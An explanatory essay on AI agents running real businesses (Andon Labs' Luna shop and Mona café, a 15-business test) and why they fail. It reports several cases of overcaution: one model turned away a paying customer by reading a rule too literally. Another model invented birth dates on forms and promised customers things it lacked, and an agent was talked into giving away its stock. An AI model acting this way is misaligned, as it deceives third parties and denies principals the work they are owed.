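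So in 2026 it signed a three-year lease on a shop in the city and gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget. Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026). Luna orders goods, sets prices, hires staff and plans their shifts. It can access the bank account, email, bookkeeping and security cameras. Human employees do the physical work and mostly communicate with Luna through Slack, a messaging app.

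Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that the shop had just under $62,000 left, which would mean its budget had shrunk by about $38,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who also found about $60,000 remaining in September. Huxiu seems to have confused the remaining money with the loss when it reported that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

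The shop had sold 800 items for about $25,000, but the computing to run Luna had cost about $26,000. Luna would therefore have lost money even if the goods, rent and staff had been free.

Better memory would have prevented some of Luna's errors:

- Luna did not schedule any staff for opening day. It evidently knew that a shop needs staff, since it had hired some, so a reliable list of unfinished tasks would probably have been enough.
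- It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone told it to look up its own rules.
- Huxiu also reports that the shop fell behind on its rent and that Luna approved leave without proper checks. A system that used its lease and its staff schedule well should avoid both.

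When the SFGate reporter asked to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Luna had misheard the word but could have corrected the mistake by checking the stock list, which should have included Olipop. Better use of available text can therefore make up for some errors of perception.

Saving corrections would have helped only partly with another of Luna's mistakes. In photographs of the shop floor, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked an employee, Felix Carson, to remove it. If Luna had saved Carson's correction, it could have stopped asking, but it would still have misread the photograph the first time.

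Memory is a less plausible explanation for Luna's pricing decisions. Luna originally told the staff not to use price tags, so customers would have had to ask it for each price over a telephone in the shop. The staff ignored this and labelled the goods. Luna also charged $48 for a book whose own label gave the price as $25. Training data that covers most of the public internet includes plenty about price tags, so at least the first decision was poor judgment rather than missing knowledge.

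The cause of one failure is unclear. After four months Luna still had no permit for the shop's awning and sign, which Carson said a human manager would have arranged long before. Luna may have been unable to submit a form, or may have failed to follow up.

The biggest problem was that few people wanted to buy anything. Carson told IEEE Spectrum that two customers came in during the first hour of a shift and neither bought anything. The SFGate reporter compared the stock to joke Christmas gifts. Co-founder Axel Backlund says in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna can do each task individually, but that making a profit may need "something more strategic".

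With perfect memory and correct facts, Luna would probably have staffed the opening, applied its own policy and paid the rent on time. It would still have had the wrong stock and a computing bill larger than its sales. If the shop had kept half of each sale after paying for the goods, it would have needed $52,000 in sales, more than twice what it had, to cover the computing bill alone.

The experiment has no comparison group, so it can't show that a human manager would have done better. A person who opened a gift shop at the same address with $100,000 might also have lost money, and the founders said from the start that they didn't expect much profit. Luna did some things well. It let local artists and traders sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop, and Carson called it a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off.

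It is also unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. Luna asks a human board for help with broken tools, missing capabilities or strategic uncertainty. Carson, however, says "It's almost like I'm running the store". Carson's account is probably more reliable here, because a model can be wrong about its own work in the same ways it can be wrong about other things.

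### What better information fixed, and what it didn't

For the second phase of its office store, Anthropic gave the agent new tools and instructions based on the first phase, but did not train a model specifically for shopkeeping. The agent became much better at finding goods, setting profitable prices and completing sales. But it still agreed to requests so readily that staff who tried to take advantage of it often could. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal later persuaded a similar machine to give away its entire stock.

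Anthropic changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each one helped. The result still suggests that better information and tools can fix an agent's bad prices, but that a tendency to give in to customers needs a different remedy. Burnell and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. They call these tendencies propensities and leave them out of their ten faculties.

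Andon Labs blames memory more directly for the problems at its Stockholm café, where Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, is in charge. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the café to sell sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window.

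That would explain why Mona bought the same things again, but not why it bought the tomatoes, which were a mistake even as a first order. A perfect record of orders also wouldn't bring in customers. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

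### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Luna and Mona started on models that were well behind the best ones of late 2026. Andon Labs' newest test used three current models: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each started five online businesses on November 30, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money, before counting the cost of computing:

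| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. The rules required delivery within 24 hours. Astra didn't understand the purpose of this rule well enough, and applied it so literally that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor and could have had one in time.

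Fable sold same-day funeral programmes and reports for building permits, but it spent heavily on advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4% and the same average price, Fable would have made about 15 more sales and taken in about $940 more, nearly enough to cover its total loss of about $1,015. Its main weakness was therefore in attracting the right people or persuading them to buy. Three days and five businesses are too few to tell how much of the low rate was bad luck.

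The models also differed in how they dealt with forms. Some websites had a field for date of birth, which an AI model doesn't have. Neon made one up twice, while Fable refused to, calling an invented date "a false statement about identity". Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times.

Neon invented dates to fill in a form field. These were not hallucinations, because Neon did not mistake them for facts it had learned. Neon also completed tasks that the other two models referred to a human, so in this test the most independent model was also the least scrupulous. Making such a model more truthful would cause it to get stuck on forms more often until websites gave agents a legitimate way to sign up.

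### Sorting the causes

The same question applies to eight common causes. The last column is for a hypothetical model that can recall every recorded fact and uses all the text it is given.

| Cause | Example | Would it still have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | An assistant tells a tenant an outdated rule on subletting | No |
| Lost instructions | Luna lost track of its own attendance policy | No |
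| Poor judgment | Luna wanted a shop without price tags | Probably |
| Misread screens and images | Luna took an electrical cover for a coaster | Yes, but perhaps only once |
| Unclear goals | A model built a job site without asking which industry | Yes |
| Missing access | Sign-up forms required a date of birth | Yes |
| Cost and delay | Luna's computing cost more than the shop's sales | Yes, though perhaps at lower cost |
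| Overstepping instructions | Neon promised customers things it did not yet have | Yes |

The table doesn't show how common each cause is, and no published count covers all eight. If false facts and lost instructions caused most failures, fixing those two would greatly improve the models even if the other six causes remained.

Some causes also overlap. When an agent clicks the wrong button, it may have misread the screen or misunderstood the task. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but the score alone doesn't show how many marks it lost through misreading.

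Better facts and context can reduce costs because an agent that finds the right document the first time makes fewer calls, but reading more text costs more.

### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

A job with many steps magnifies every one of these causes. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the agent needs all *n* steps to succeed, the chance of finishing the job is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*:

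| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is one reason an improvement that looks small on short questions can matter a great deal for an agent.

The benefit of preventing factual errors and lost context depends on the share of failures they cause. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps, and false facts and lost instructions cause 40% of those failures. Eliminating these causes would cut the failure rate to 0.6% and raise the chance of finishing 100 steps without a failure from 37% to 55%. If they caused 90% of the failures, eliminating them would raise that chance to 90%.

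The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, an agent might make no mistakes on nine jobs out of ten but get 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth because it misunderstood the job. Its average success per step would still be 99%, but it would finish about 90% of its 100-step jobs rather than the 37% the formula gives.

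It also ignores recovery. A programmer makes many mistakes in a day and still delivers working code, because tests expose most of them. Suppose an agent errs at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unrepaired error, and the agent completes 100 steps without one 90% of the time.

This reply is strongest for software, where a test can reveal an error and the agent can restore the old version. It is weaker for a shop, because Luna can correct a price the next day but can't fully undo a dismissal, and no test would have shown that customers didn't want the stock. Checking also tends to miss misconceptions, just as asking a model the same factual question twice does. If Luna mistakes an electrical cover for a coaster, it may make the same mistake when it looks at the photograph again.

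### The same task, several times

Someone who relies on an agent every week also needs to know whether it will succeed next week at a task it completed today. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeating a task, especially a complex one with several steps, can produce "wildly different results". Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two runs of the same task can diverge early and end with very different results.

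An average score can hide how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents each score 60%. The first solves the same 60% of tasks every time, so its chance of solving a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is 60%. The second has a 60% chance on each attempt at any task, so its chance of eight successes in a row is under 2%, though it will almost certainly solve the task at least once in eight attempts.

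Which agent is better depends on the work. A search for a mathematical proof needs only one success, because a computer can pick out the correct attempt, but a payroll has to be right every month. This helps explain why models can make discoveries that no person has made and still be unsuitable for routine office work.

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle customer service requests. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but it succeeded eight times in a row on fewer than 25% of them. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, that figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o therefore handled some requests reliably and others only by luck, which is useful to know if an employer can tell which are which.

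Newer models are much more capable, but their consistency seems to have improved less. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks. They measured whether repeated runs agreed, whether small changes to the task caused failures, and whether failures were predictable and limited in severity. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. The study came out in February, so it doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

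Requiring more reliability also lowers the limit on how long a task an agent can take on. Huxiu reports that this limit falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. It gives these figures for GPT-6, although 12 hours was METR's estimate for the older Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's curve, the two figures would imply a limit of about 20 seconds at 99% reliability, but this is only an extrapolation.

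Accurate facts would reduce some of the variation between runs, because the model would have less to guess. Runs could still differ on choices for which the facts allow several answers, such as which product to sell. Two human managers would also choose differently, so this variation is a fault only if some of the choices are bad.

### Harder work for trusted systems

Andon Labs gave its agents a shop to run because vending machines had become too easy. It has since released Pion, the platform it uses to run its businesses, as a research preview for other organizations. Employers will probably also give a system harder work once it becomes dependable at one job, so users may keep meeting failures at a similar rate even as the models improve.

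Greater capability would reduce some of these limits more than others. Models should state false facts and lose track of instructions less often on any given task, and better vision should help them misread fewer screens. Unclear goals will remain as long as people ask for things they haven't fully thought through, although a model that asks a good question after 20 seconds wastes less of their time. Access depends largely on banks, city offices and websites. A more capable model can fill in a form faster, but it still can't meet a requirement that the applicant be a legal adult.

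Undetected errors could become more common even as models make fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its reports and a careful reviewer catches nine out of ten, so 1% of reports go out with an error. A better agent makes an error in only 2%, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, starts to skim and catches only three out of ten. As a result, 1.4% of reports go out with an error. If the employer also assigns the better agent ten times as many reports, the number that go out with an error rises fourteenfold.

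Those numbers are invented. An employer can avoid the result by checking random samples or planting known errors to keep reviewers alert. It would also help if the model flagged statements in which it had low confidence, but this would miss the errors it made with high confidence. For example, Astra would not have flagged its reading of the 24-hour rule if it had high confidence that the rule required it to turn the customer away.

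Authority makes an AI's mistakes even more serious, because Luna can fire an employee it misjudges, while a chatbot can only give bad advice. Luna's decision to fire the worker for lateness led some advocates to warn of "robo-bosses", according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). That decision looks defensible, since few human managers would keep someone who was late for three quarters of their shifts. But Luna could have used the same authority to fire a punctual employee after misreading a timesheet.

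Developers and employers can limit such damage without making the model more intelligent. They can cap its spending, require a person to approve dismissals, and delay irreversible actions. In the test of 15 businesses, a model could lose at most its starting $1,000 on each business. Each safeguard also removes some of the independence that the work test requires, and an employer must decide how much to restore as the system's record improves.
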